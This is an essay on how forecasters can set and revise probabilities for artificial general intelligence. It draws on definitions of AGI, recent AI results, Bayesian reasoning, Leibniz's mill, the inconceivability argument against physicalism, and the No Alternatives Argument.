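# Setting Prior Probabilities for Artificial General Intelligence under Deep Uncertainty

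## Possibility, priors and deep uncertainty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The ambition is as old as the field. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) traces it to Alan Turing's speculations about "machine intelligence" in the early 1940s and to a 1955 proposal for a Dartmouth College summer project. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The label "AGI" came into use later. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) recounts how a small group of researchers adopted it in the 1990s, during a slump in the field, when anyone who talked of building thinking machines risked being seen as "a nutcase". The idea has since guided trillions of dollars of investment. Forecasters now publish probabilities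 for AGI's arrival without a settled theory of how any mind works, so it is fair to ask where such a probability could come from and what should change it.

### Three questions about AGI

"Could there be AGI?" combines several questions. AGI is possible in principle if no law of logic or physics rules it out. It is buildable in practice if people could achieve it with the time, money, computing power and methods they could have. Whether it will exist by a given year is a separate question. For example, a bridge across the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody expects one to exist by 2040.

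Rapaport's case for optimism is about whether AI is possible in principle. Rapaport treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm could carry it out. Because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition isn't computable. Mathematicians accept a proof of this kind for another problem, which shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. No argument against AI has won that kind of acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will. The argument also leaves out physical limits, so someone who accepts it learns little about whether people could build such a system and nothing about when.

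A simple equation connects buildability with dates:

P(AGI by year T) = P(buildable) × P(by T, given buildable)

The probability that AGI arrives by a given date is exactly the probability that it is buildable times the probability that it arrives by then if it is buildable, because an AGI that exists must have been buildable. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 90% likely that AGI is buildable, and 40% likely that it arrives by 2040 if it is. The forecast for 2040 is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. A second forecaster who gives 45% to buildability and 80% to arrival by 2040 if buildable also ends up at 36%. But the first expects AGI to come, though probably after 2040, while the second thinks it will probably arrive by 2040 or never.

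Possibility in principle sets an upper limit on the probability that AGI can be built, since nothing can be built that logic or physics forbids. A proof of impossibility would reduce the whole product to zero, but a proof of possibility would remove only one reason for doubt, and someone could accept it and still put buildability at 10%. Published dates often leave out the first factor. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explicitly and largely assume that investment and technical improvement will continue, and they report that experts disagree about feasibility as well as timing.

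### What counts as AGI

A probability must be assigned to a specific event, but "AGI" can refer to several. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised economic know-how. They adapted psychological tests designed for people and sorted them into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

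Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford use a more generous standard. According to Musser, they declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the large language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability, so the first language models were general even though they were clumsy, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability.

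The same evidence about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, leads to very different verdicts under different definitions of AGI. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, models of its generation were AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored it at 27%. It plainly did not meet the standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring scheme also produces some odd results. GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached 57% despite a zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the scheme uses equal weights, a system that could not retain what it learned but had perfect marks elsewhere would score 90%, though an employer might find it useless for many jobs.

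How AGI is defined also affects when people expect it to arrive. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

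Some critics would give up the term "AGI". Hanna and Bender think that it lacks a precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people selling the technology. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level" on the more technical grounds that people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that no canonical list of tasks exists on which to compare them with a machine. The same objection applies to "as well as a human" in the definition of AGI as all-round cognitive ability. It matters less for forecasting than for theory. A forecaster needs an event that people could recognise if it happened, and can come reasonably close to defining one by naming the comparison (a typical worker, a well-educated adult, a leading expert) and keeping to it.

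None of these definitions mentions consciousness. AGI, in the sense of all-round cognitive ability, depends on what a system can do. A machine that diagnosed illnesses, wrote novels and ran a company as well as people do would qualify even if it felt nothing. Everyday usage is looser, and Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" really mean superhuman intelligence, or are wondering whether the system has a soul. Rapaport counts consciousness as one aspect of cognition, alongside belief, emotion and planning, so complete success for AI in Rapaport's sense demands more than AGI does. This difference matters for the probabilities because an argument that no machine could be conscious gives no reason to doubt AGI without the further premise that some cognitive tasks require consciousness.

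### AI systems in December 2026

The strongest systems can now do work that would have sounded like AGI a few years ago. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found while working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that the score rose to 99.9% when the testing software preserved the model's reasoning from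 one request to the next. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and from that one prompt it worked out the controls and wrote six games. Ordinary office work has proved harder. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65% of the requirements, and every output would have needed revision or been discarded. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short of the standard for employees.

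Opinions differ on whether this is AGI. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society points out, and no generally accepted test exists. Mollick, whose standard is matching most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. It built an accurate website about a notoriously hard literature course, but did not notice that the first version was joyless. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the entire internet to learn. His objection is to how the system gets its abilities, so it wouldn't disqualify one that could do everything people do.

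If AGI means all-round cognitive ability, the Epoch results are more informative. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models, a mistake that a competent researcher would be expected to catch. The tasks come from a single organisation, and Epoch has already handed one of them, making basic charts, over to AI. But a system that often fails at the open-ended parts of routine research does not yet meet the standard of doing virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

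### Revising a probability

The probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

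Take the forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 36% chance, or odds of 9 to 16. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if AGI is coming by 2040, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. If the milestone is reached by 2030, the odds become 27 to 16, and the forecast rises from 36% to about 63%.

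An impressive event can be weak evidence if it was likely either way. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their top scores within two years of release. Another high score is therefore roughly what everyone should expect. If a high score is 95% likely when AGI will arrive by 2040 and 80% likely when it won't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and the forecast rises from 36% to 40%. A ratio of exactly 1 would leave the forecast unchanged. The same check applies to bafflement about how a machine could think, which counts against AGI only to the extent that people would be less baffled if AGI were buildable.

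Bayes' rule does not supply the prior probability it starts from. One way to set a prior is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. These cases make up a reference class, and the base rate is how often an event happened among them. Choosing the class is hard. Someone forecasting how quickly AGI would affect the economy could reasonably look to electricity, where productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after first adoption, or to internet software such as ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The two comparisons suggest answers decades apart. For the arrival of AGI itself, the choice is even harder, because nobody has built one before.

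The inside view starts from a model of how the particular case works. A well-known example is the Biological Anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates the computing power needed to match a brain and projects when that much will be available. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed, and later updates moved the date earlier. Forecasts can go wrong when an inside view's model omits a relevant factor or an outside view uses a poor comparison. Many forecasters combine the two views, using a base rate as the prior and updating on what they know about the case.

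### When uncertainty is deep

Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. A roulette player, by contrast, knows the odds, and a car insurer can estimate them from millions of past drivers, using a fairly uncontroversial way of counting them. Uncertainty about AGI is deep. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Few past forecasts of AGI have come due, so there is little evidence of which forecasters are good.

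More evidence does not necessarily resolve disagreements about the probability of AGI. Two people with different priors will tend to converge if they assign similar likelihood ratios to what they see, but they may not if they hold rival models of intelligence. Suppose an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. One person might reason that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check every step, so such a proof was likely whether or not AGI is near. Another might think that such a discovery takes general reasoning, and greatly increase their estimate of the probability that AGI is near.

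Some theorists respond to deep uncertainty by replacing the single probability with a set of them. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios, much as defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its likelihood. The advice is sensible, but it still relies on probabilities. Planners can't prepare for every conceivable future, and choosing the "plausible" ones requires a rough judgment of how likely they are.

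## Leibniz's mill and the argument from inconceivability

Someone who cannot see how a machine could think may put the probability of AGI close to zero for that reason alone. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the classic statement of this doubt in one paragraph of a short summary of his metaphysics, which he began in 1714. Philosophers still disagree about what his argument is, and a recent, related argument is much harder to answer.

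### A machine the size of a mill

In *Monadology*, Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds only "parts that work upon one another", and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perceptions occur in simple substances, which have no parts, and never in a machine.

Enlarging the machine addresses the objection that the explanation might lie in parts too small to see. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, discusses a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle in which Leibniz answers this objection directly. Leibniz wrote that seeing even the smallest parts of a body would not help, because a finer machine differs from a mill only in degree. He thought the same about brains, because traces in a brain could picture the world no more accurately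 than a mirror, which perceives nothing.

On the simplest reading, the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has nothing to work with except the shapes, sizes and motions of its parts.
2. We cannot see how shapes, sizes and motions could produce a perception.
3. So shapes, sizes and motions cannot produce a perception.
4. So no machine perceives.

Line 3 moves from "we cannot see how" to "it is not so". Leibniz thought this step was sometimes legitimate. He believed that God would not create a world with inexplicable connections, so some creature could in principle understand everything in the natural order. If that is right, a connection that no creature could ever understand does not exist in nature. But this principle gives no way to tell such a connection from one that people have not yet understood. Leibniz knew the difference mattered, since he granted that "we must not deny what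 we cannot understand" and claimed a right to deny only what is absolutely unintelligible.

Leibniz used the same reasoning against Isaac Newton's theory of gravity in the preface to his *New Essays*, shortly before the mill appears. He argued that because nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation of how matter attracts other matter, matter could not naturally have that power. As Duncan points out, Newton was right on this issue. Leibniz had allowed only explanations in which bodies push one another, and had treated everything else as inexplicable. His mistake shows how hard it is, even for a very able thinker, to judge that something has no explanation. It doesn't prove that he was also wrong about minds, since a wider range of physical forces might do nothing to explain thought.

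*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* (Lodge 2014) offers a more charitable reading, based on a reply to Bayle in which Leibniz denied that being unable to conceive of something proves it impossible. The person making the argument has to show where the thing "conflicts with reason". Lodge finds such a conflict in Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in a single, undivided thing. Matter is always divisible, so no machine is undivided in the required sense, and no machine perceives. This version has no gap at line 3, but a materialist has no reason to accept the definition. Duncan thinks that the definition explains why Leibniz himself believed the conclusion, and that he appealed to what we cannot conceive in order to persuade everyone else.

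### The modern inconceivability argument

Physicalism about consciousness is the view that physical facts fully account for conscious experience. The best-known argument against it starts from something that people apparently can conceive, a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Critics answer that people can conceive of things that are not possible. Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, avoids that answer by starting from something he thinks nobody can conceive:

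1. It is inconceivable that an experience occurs wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If that is inconceivable, then it is not the case.
3. If no experience occurs wholly in virtue of physical facts, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Wholly in virtue of" concerns what a thing consists in, not what causes it. When cars slow down after an accident and the cars behind them slow almost to a stop for miles, there is a traffic jam wholly in virtue of those facts, and anyone can conceive of this. A bearded man saying "abra kadabra" might conceivably cause a traffic jam, but the jam could not consist in his saying it. No one can conceive of a lump of matter being bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter holds that an experience of pink consisting entirely in the movements of colourless atoms is inconceivable in the same way.

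A claim is conceivable, in the demanding sense used here, if an ideal mind with all the relevant concepts and unlimited memory and attention could coherently picture a situation and recognise that the claim is true in it. Cutter argues in stages that even such a mind could not conceive of an experience consisting in something physical. An experience of pink does not seem to be the kind of thing that could consist in an arrangement of shapes. Adding motion, causal relations among the parts, or mathematical relations among the states doesn't appear to help. If physics describes only structure and how structure changes, a more advanced physics would only describe more of the same. Cutter admits that this reasoning falls well short of settling the matter.

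The step from inconceivable to false rests on what Cutter calls Intelligibility, the claim that every truth is conceivable by some possible mind. Cutter finds this plausible and suggests that ambitious science may take it for granted, but he does not rely on it in full, because the world might have basic properties that no mind could conceive of. His argument needs only two narrower claims. One is that all physical truths are conceivable. The other is that if B holds wholly in virtue of A, and a mind can conceive of A and B, separately and together, then it can conceive of B holding in virtue of A.

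Cutter defends the claim about A and B by saying that he knows of no plausible exception outside the study of consciousness, so making an exception for consciousness alone looks like special pleading. This puts some pressure on the physicalist, but perhaps less than it seems to. People usually learn that one thing consists in another by coming to understand how it does, so any cases that no mind could understand would be missing from anyone's list of known examples. A list without exceptions is therefore roughly what we should expect whether or not exceptions exist.

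Cutter's comparisons also differ from the case of the brain in having known counterexamples. We can easily be sure that nothing is pink wholly in virtue of being spherical, because there are blue spheres. Similarly, men have said "abra kadabra" on empty roads. The equivalent for consciousness would be a brain in exactly the same physical state as a conscious person's but with no experience, and nobody has found one. A critic of physicalism could ask us to imagine such a brain, but that is the older argument from conceivability, whose difficulties Cutter wanted to escape. He would reply that the pink lump is obviously impossible even if we never think of blue spheres, and the two sides may simply have different intuitions about this.

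The largest difficulty is that "inconceivable" is ambiguous. If it means "inconceivable to people now", the first premise is easy to accept, but the second is implausible, since many truths were once inconceivable to everyone. If it means "inconceivable to an ideal mind", the second premise is much more plausible, but the first is hard to know. People can be sure of some facts about ideal minds, such as that none could conceive of 0 being equal to 1, but it is much harder to know whether an ideal mind could see how a brain gives rise to an experience. Leibniz's verdict on gravity is a reason to be cautious about this question.

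### Finding something inconceivable and failing to conceive it

Stephen Yablo's 1993 paper *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* helps show what has gone wrong in the mill argument. On Yablo's account, a person conceives of a claim by imagining a situation in which they take the claim to be true. A person finds a claim inconceivable when it seems false in every situation they can imagine. Many claims fit neither description, and Yablo calls these undecidable. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. No thought experiment he could perform made it seem either possible or impossible.

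A round square is inconceivable in Yablo's sense. In *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, Steffensen (2015) describes someone who tries to merge a mental image of a square with one of a circle and finds that doing so always destroys one of the two shapes. The person can identify why the attempt fails.

By contrast, nothing about the wheels in Leibniz's mill excludes a perception. The visitor looks for something that would explain one and doesn't find it. The thought experiment begins by supposing that the machine thinks, and this never leads to a contradiction. So the visitor has failed to conceive how the machine thinks, but hasn't found it inconceivable that it does. Cutter makes a stronger claim about the experience of pink, because he thinks the case resembles the round square. A physicalist can reply that it is closer to Goldbach's conjecture.

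A mere failure to conceive supports much less, because the person may be tired, may lack a concept or may not have tried for long. Steffensen nonetheless thinks that a failure can sometimes be good evidence, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bob Hale. A detective who examines a window after a burglary and finds no sign of forced entry can reasonably conclude that the burglar got in some other way. She is assuming that a forced entry would have left marks and that she would have noticed them. Similarly, someone who argues from "I can't conceive of it" to "it is impossible" has to assume that if the thing were possible it would be conceivable, and that if it were conceivable they would have conceived of it.

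Leibniz had no good grounds for the second assumption. He could not have explained how a machine might translate a letter from Latin into French or recognise a friend's face, because the explanation uses ideas that nobody had in 1714, such as a stored program and a network of artificial neurons that adjusts itself to examples. Machines now do both. He would have failed to explain these abilities whether or not they were possible, so under Bayes' rule his failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same doubt applies to his failure to explain perception, although nobody has yet explained perception mechanically.

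A person's assumptions can also make something seem impossible when it isn't. Steffensen discusses the philosopher Dominic Gregory, who says he cannot imagine parallel lines meeting, even though they can. Steffensen suggests that Gregory may be picturing only flat space, where they cannot. Leibniz's verdict on gravity has a similar explanation, because he had found only that clockwork cannot explain gravity.

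Being able to imagine a thinking machine is not good evidence that one is possible, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) describes Peter van Inwagen's view that judgments about what is possible are like judgments of distance by eye, fairly reliable for a table across the room but unreliable in more remote cases. Anyone can picture a thinking robot because many films show one, but films leave out the details that would determine whether the robot could work.

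### Turing, Minsky and Dennett

Alan Turing suggested in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the feeling that machines cannot think may come from limited experience rather than insight. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. Nearly all of them are ugly, serve one narrow purpose and behave in very few ways, so the person naturally concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing attributed many of these limitations to the small storage capacity of most machines. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Leibniz's mill is a particularly poor example to generalize from, since it does one job and stores no information.

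Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, applied a similar diagnosis to creativity in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). Many people conclude that no machine could be creative because they believe that creativity is a gift nobody can explain and that anything a machine does can be explained. Minsky objected to the inference that "just because we can't explain it now", nobody ever could, though he did not blame anyone for being unable to explain how great composers work. He thought that people were starting with the wrong examples, since they could not explain ordinary conversation either, and that creative people mostly combine ordinary abilities in an unusual way. As a test, he suggested taking the sentence "computers can't do this, because they have no thoughts" and replacing the ending with the statement that they can only carry out extremely complicated processes, possibly millions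 of them at once. The objection then becomes much less convincing, though the new ending fairly describes a computer.

Imagination also depends on the technology of the day. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett notes that René Descartes took his idea of a machine from the clockwork automata of the seventeenth century. Descartes could see that ten thousand tiny gears would not hold a sensible conversation. Neither he nor Leibniz would have bothered to ask about a million gears turning millions of times a second. The idea was not contradictory, but they could not have taken it seriously. Dennett thought his fellow philosophers were still confusing real proofs of impossibility with "mere failures of imagination". He later named this habit Philosophers' Syndrome, "mistaking a failure of the imagination for an insight into necessity". He wrote that philosophers try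 to tell the two apart by further argument, whereas AI researchers answer "Build it and see."

A defender of Leibniz has several good answers, the first being that speed and size are irrelevant. Leibniz had already said that a finer machine differs from a mill only in degree, and a million fast gears are still parts pushing one another. Dennett's example shows that earlier thinkers underestimated what machines could do, but it doesn't show whether machines perceive anything.

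The defender can add that explaining where an intuition comes from does not show that it is false. Cutter makes this point about psychological explanations of why people can't conceive of an experience consisting in physical events. There is presumably a psychological explanation of why nobody can conceive of something longer than itself, but it is still true that nothing is longer than itself. Turing's account of how people come to distrust machines doesn't settle whether they are right to. It does make the intuition weaker evidence by itself, because people would probably have it whether or not it were true.

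The mystery's persistence also matters. Engineers can now inspect every number inside an artificial neural network, a far better view than Leibniz's visitor had, yet they still find nothing that obviously explains an experience. Minsky would reply that failing to find an explanation so far doesn't mean we never will. That is fair, but someone could say the same after any length of time, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what would count against it. Building a machine that writes good poetry doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that a machine can write good poems but leaves it as unclear as before whether the machine enjoys them.

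### What the argument would show about AGI

Even if the argument succeeds, and no experience consists entirely in physical events, it does not follow that machines cannot be conscious. The conclusion applies to brains as much as to computers, and people are conscious, so their consciousness must involve something beyond the physical facts. The argument does not show that computers lack this further thing. Cutter explicitly leaves room for the view that matter has a hidden inner nature that physics does not describe and that helps to make up experience. On that view, the matter in computers would have such a nature too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, Leibniz himself believed that everything, including plants and inanimate objects, has a mind or something like one.

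Even if machines cannot be conscious, that would not rule out AGI, which is defined only by performance. Leibniz wrote in the 1702 letter that a machine could conceivably produce "the most wonderful things in the world", but never perceive them. Descartes made a riskier claim about performance. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he predicted that a machine might utter words but could never adapt them to what people said in its presence. Chatbots now do this, which refutes Descartes's prediction but does not affect Leibniz's claim about perception.

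Leibniz used "perception" more broadly than most people do, to include representations that the perceiver is not aware of. This complicates the argument because a machine that could not represent anything would be bad at most cognitive tasks. However, Leibniz distinguished perception from expression, which requires only a regular correspondence between two things. A map expresses a city, and Duncan notes that mirrors, mills and brains can all express other things. A program that plans a route needs its internal states to correspond to the streets in an orderly way, but it doesn't need to be an undivided substance.

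The argument therefore counts against AGI only if some cognitive task requires consciousness, and it is hard to say which one does. If a machine performs a task said to require consciousness, such as proving a theorem or comforting a friend, then either the machine is conscious or the task did not require consciousness. Either way, that task is no longer an obstacle to AGI, so the argument can apply only to tasks that machines have not yet done.

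Suppose a forecaster would otherwise put the probability that AGI is buildable at 90%. After reading Leibniz and Cutter, the forecaster thinks it 70% likely that machines cannot be conscious, and 10% likely that, if they cannot, this prevents them from doing some necessary task. The chance that this blocks AGI is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. If other obstacles are independent of it, the probability that AGI is buildable falls from 90% to about 84%. Even a forecaster who was certain that no machine could be conscious would drop only to 81%, unless they also had a reason to think that the necessary tasks require consciousness.

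## When failure to find a design counts as evidence

A long search by many capable people can give stronger evidence than Leibniz's visitor had, since he looked around only one imaginary machine. Divers who spend a week searching a small pond and find no car have good reason to believe there isn't one. Researchers have looked for a way to build AGI since the 1950s, and nobody has yet clearly succeeded. How much this should lower the probability that AGI can be built depends on how likely the search was to succeed if a workable design exists. Philosophers of science have studied a very similar problem about theories.

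### Failing to find an alternative theory

Scientists sometimes trust a theory for decades before they can test it. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would find some version of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles acquire mass. They were confident partly because nobody had found another theory that fitted the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue that such a failure can be indirect evidence for a theory, even though the theory doesn't predict what physicists will think of. The failure suggests that few alternatives exist, and if few exist, the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right.

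The argument uses four variables:

- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have looked for an alternative and have not found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Changing the value of one parameter doesn't produce a new theory.
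- D: the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem, the scientists' ability and their resources.

Dawid and colleagues then make five assumptions:

1. If you know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells you nothing more about the theory. In symbols, P(T | Y, F) = P(T | Y).
2. The number of alternatives and the difficulty are independent, so P(Y, D) = P(Y) × P(D).
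3. Failure never becomes more likely as the number of alternatives rises, or less likely as the difficulty rises. Writing fₖⱼ for P(F | Y = k, D = j), fₖⱼ never increases with k and never decreases with j.
4. The theory never becomes more likely to be adequate as the number of alternatives rises. Writing tₖ for P(T | Y = k), tₖ never increases with k.
5. At least one difference is real. There are two numbers i < k, both with a probability above zero, for which tᵢ > tₖ and, at some possible level of difficulty j, fᵢⱼ > fₖⱼ.

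It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failure raises the probability of the theory. The proof is short. Failure raises the probability of T exactly when P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F), and under the first two assumptions the difference between them is

½ Σ P(D = j) P(Y = i) P(Y = k) (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over every level of difficulty j and every pair of numbers i and k. When i is smaller than k, neither bracket is negative. When i is larger, neither is positive. The product is therefore never below zero, and the fifth assumption makes at least one product positive.

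The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it. The second assumption looks doubtful because problems with few solutions may also tend to be hard, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the result without it.

The fourth assumption is more controversial. Dawid and colleagues defend it by saying that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the true theory when false ones also fit the data, so they are more likely to be right when there are fewer false ones. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, replies on behalf of empiricists, who think that only observations of a theory's own subject matter can support it. He asks why a theory should be more probable if it has a hundred unknown rivals than if it has a million. Scientists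 did not choose the theory at random, and treating their choice as a reason to believe it already relies on the indirect kind of evidence that empiricists reject. One could instead divide the probability equally among all the candidates, but van Basshuysen sees no justification for doing so with hypotheses "we have absolutely no idea about".

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses start at 10% each, and a background theory is true exactly when one of the first five is. Ruling out the first hypothesis lowers the background theory from 50% to about 44%. He concludes that the other four hypotheses linked to the theory should fall slightly below 10%, even though they now have fewer rivals. This seems to count the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule raises each of the nine survivors to 11.1%, and four survivors at 11.1% add up to the background theory's 44%. His general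 objection is better than his example, because a person who sees no reason to accept the fourth assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The theorem guarantees that the probability rises, but the rise may be negligible. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that a rise from 50% to 50.0001% would satisfy it. Menon thinks that a significant rise requires implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Both could be right about different fields.

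### Finding no argument for a claim

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, applied the same mathematics to a different kind of search. One of their examples is a person who can find no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, and so leaves it on. Let H be the claim that the fan is dangerous, Y the number of good arguments for H, and F the fact that the person has not found one. The conditions are:

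1. The person is unsure how many good arguments exist, so P(Y = i) < 1 for every i.
2. The more good arguments there are, the more likely H is. P(H | Y = i) increases with i.
3. The more there are, the less likely the person is to have found none. P(F | Y = i) decreases with i.
4. Once the number is known, the failure adds nothing. P(H | Y, F) = P(H | Y).

Suppose also that two numbers of arguments, i < j, both have a probability above zero, that failure is more likely with i arguments than with j, and that H is less likely with i than with j. Then P(H | F) < P(H), so finding no argument for the claim lowers its probability. (The published theorem has i > j, which contradicts the third condition and must be a slip.) Failure had the opposite effect in the case of theories because the missing items were rivals, whereas here they would have supported the claim.

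One objection is that the person may not have found a good argument that the fan is safe either, which by the same reasoning should make the fan seem more dangerous. Eva and Hartmann accept this and say that anyone who counts only one of the two failures is ignoring relevant evidence. They allow an exception when one side has no independent arguments to look for. The philosopher N. R. Hanson thought that claims about existence were like this. Nobody has a separate proof that green goblins don't exist, and people disbelieve in them because there is no good reason to believe in them. Eva and Hartmann regard the exception as controversial when the claim is that God exists. Menon rejects the whole analogy between missing arguments and missing theories.

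### A failed search for a mind

What follows applies these philosophers' ideas to AGI, which none of them was writing about. Let H be the claim that at least one workable AGI design exists, meaning one that people could build in practice. Let Y be the number of such designs, and F the fact that nobody has found one.

Eva and Hartmann's conditions fit this case well. H is false if Y is 0 and true if Y is 1 or more, so its probability never falls as Y rises. A search is less likely to fail if there are many designs. Once Y is known, the failure of the search gives no further evidence about whether there is at least one design. Van Basshuysen's objection to the fourth assumption about theories has little force here, because the number of designs determines by definition whether a design exists. He could still fairly ask where the prior probabilities come from.

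Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a workable design exists. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, whether or not there is a design. If one exists, the search fails with a probability of 10% when the problem is easy and 95% when it is hard. If none exists, the search always fails. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that the search fails | After it fails |
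|---|---|---|---|
| A design exists, easy | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| A design exists, hard | 40% | 95% | 61% |
| No design exists, easy | 10% | 100% | 16% |
| No design exists, hard | 10% | 100% | 16% |

Multiplying the first two columns of numbers gives 4%, 38%, 10% and 10%, which add up to a 62% overall chance of failure. Dividing each result by 62% gives the last column, which sums to 99% because of rounding. The probability that a design exists falls from 80% to 68%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77%.

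The forecaster has become more pessimistic, but the most likely explanation of the failure is that a design exists and is hard to find. Dawid and colleagues identified this as a general weakness of their argument. A failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too difficult for current science, and may support it more strongly than the hypothesis that no design exists. They add that the comparison can depend on how one measures support, as it does here. "Hard" gains 27 percentage points, while "no design exists" gains only 12. Relative to their starting probabilities, however, "no design exists" grows slightly more, by 61% against 55%.

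How far the probability falls depends almost entirely on how good the search was. A forecaster who knew the problem was easy would drop from 80% to 29%, while one who knew it was hard would drop only to 79%. When Leibniz imagined the mill, he was in roughly the position of someone who had barely searched. Such a person, with a 99% chance of failing even if a design existed, would drop from 80% to 79.8%.

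Much of the history of AI research may belong near the weak end of this range. If AGI needs anything like the computing power of a modern data centre, researchers using the computers of 1970 were almost certain to fail, so their failure is very weak evidence about whether AGI can be built. The failures of the past few years are stronger evidence because researchers are much better equipped. But these researchers have also built systems that prove famous theorems and write software, so a forecaster has to consider how close they have come to a complete design as well as their failure to find one.

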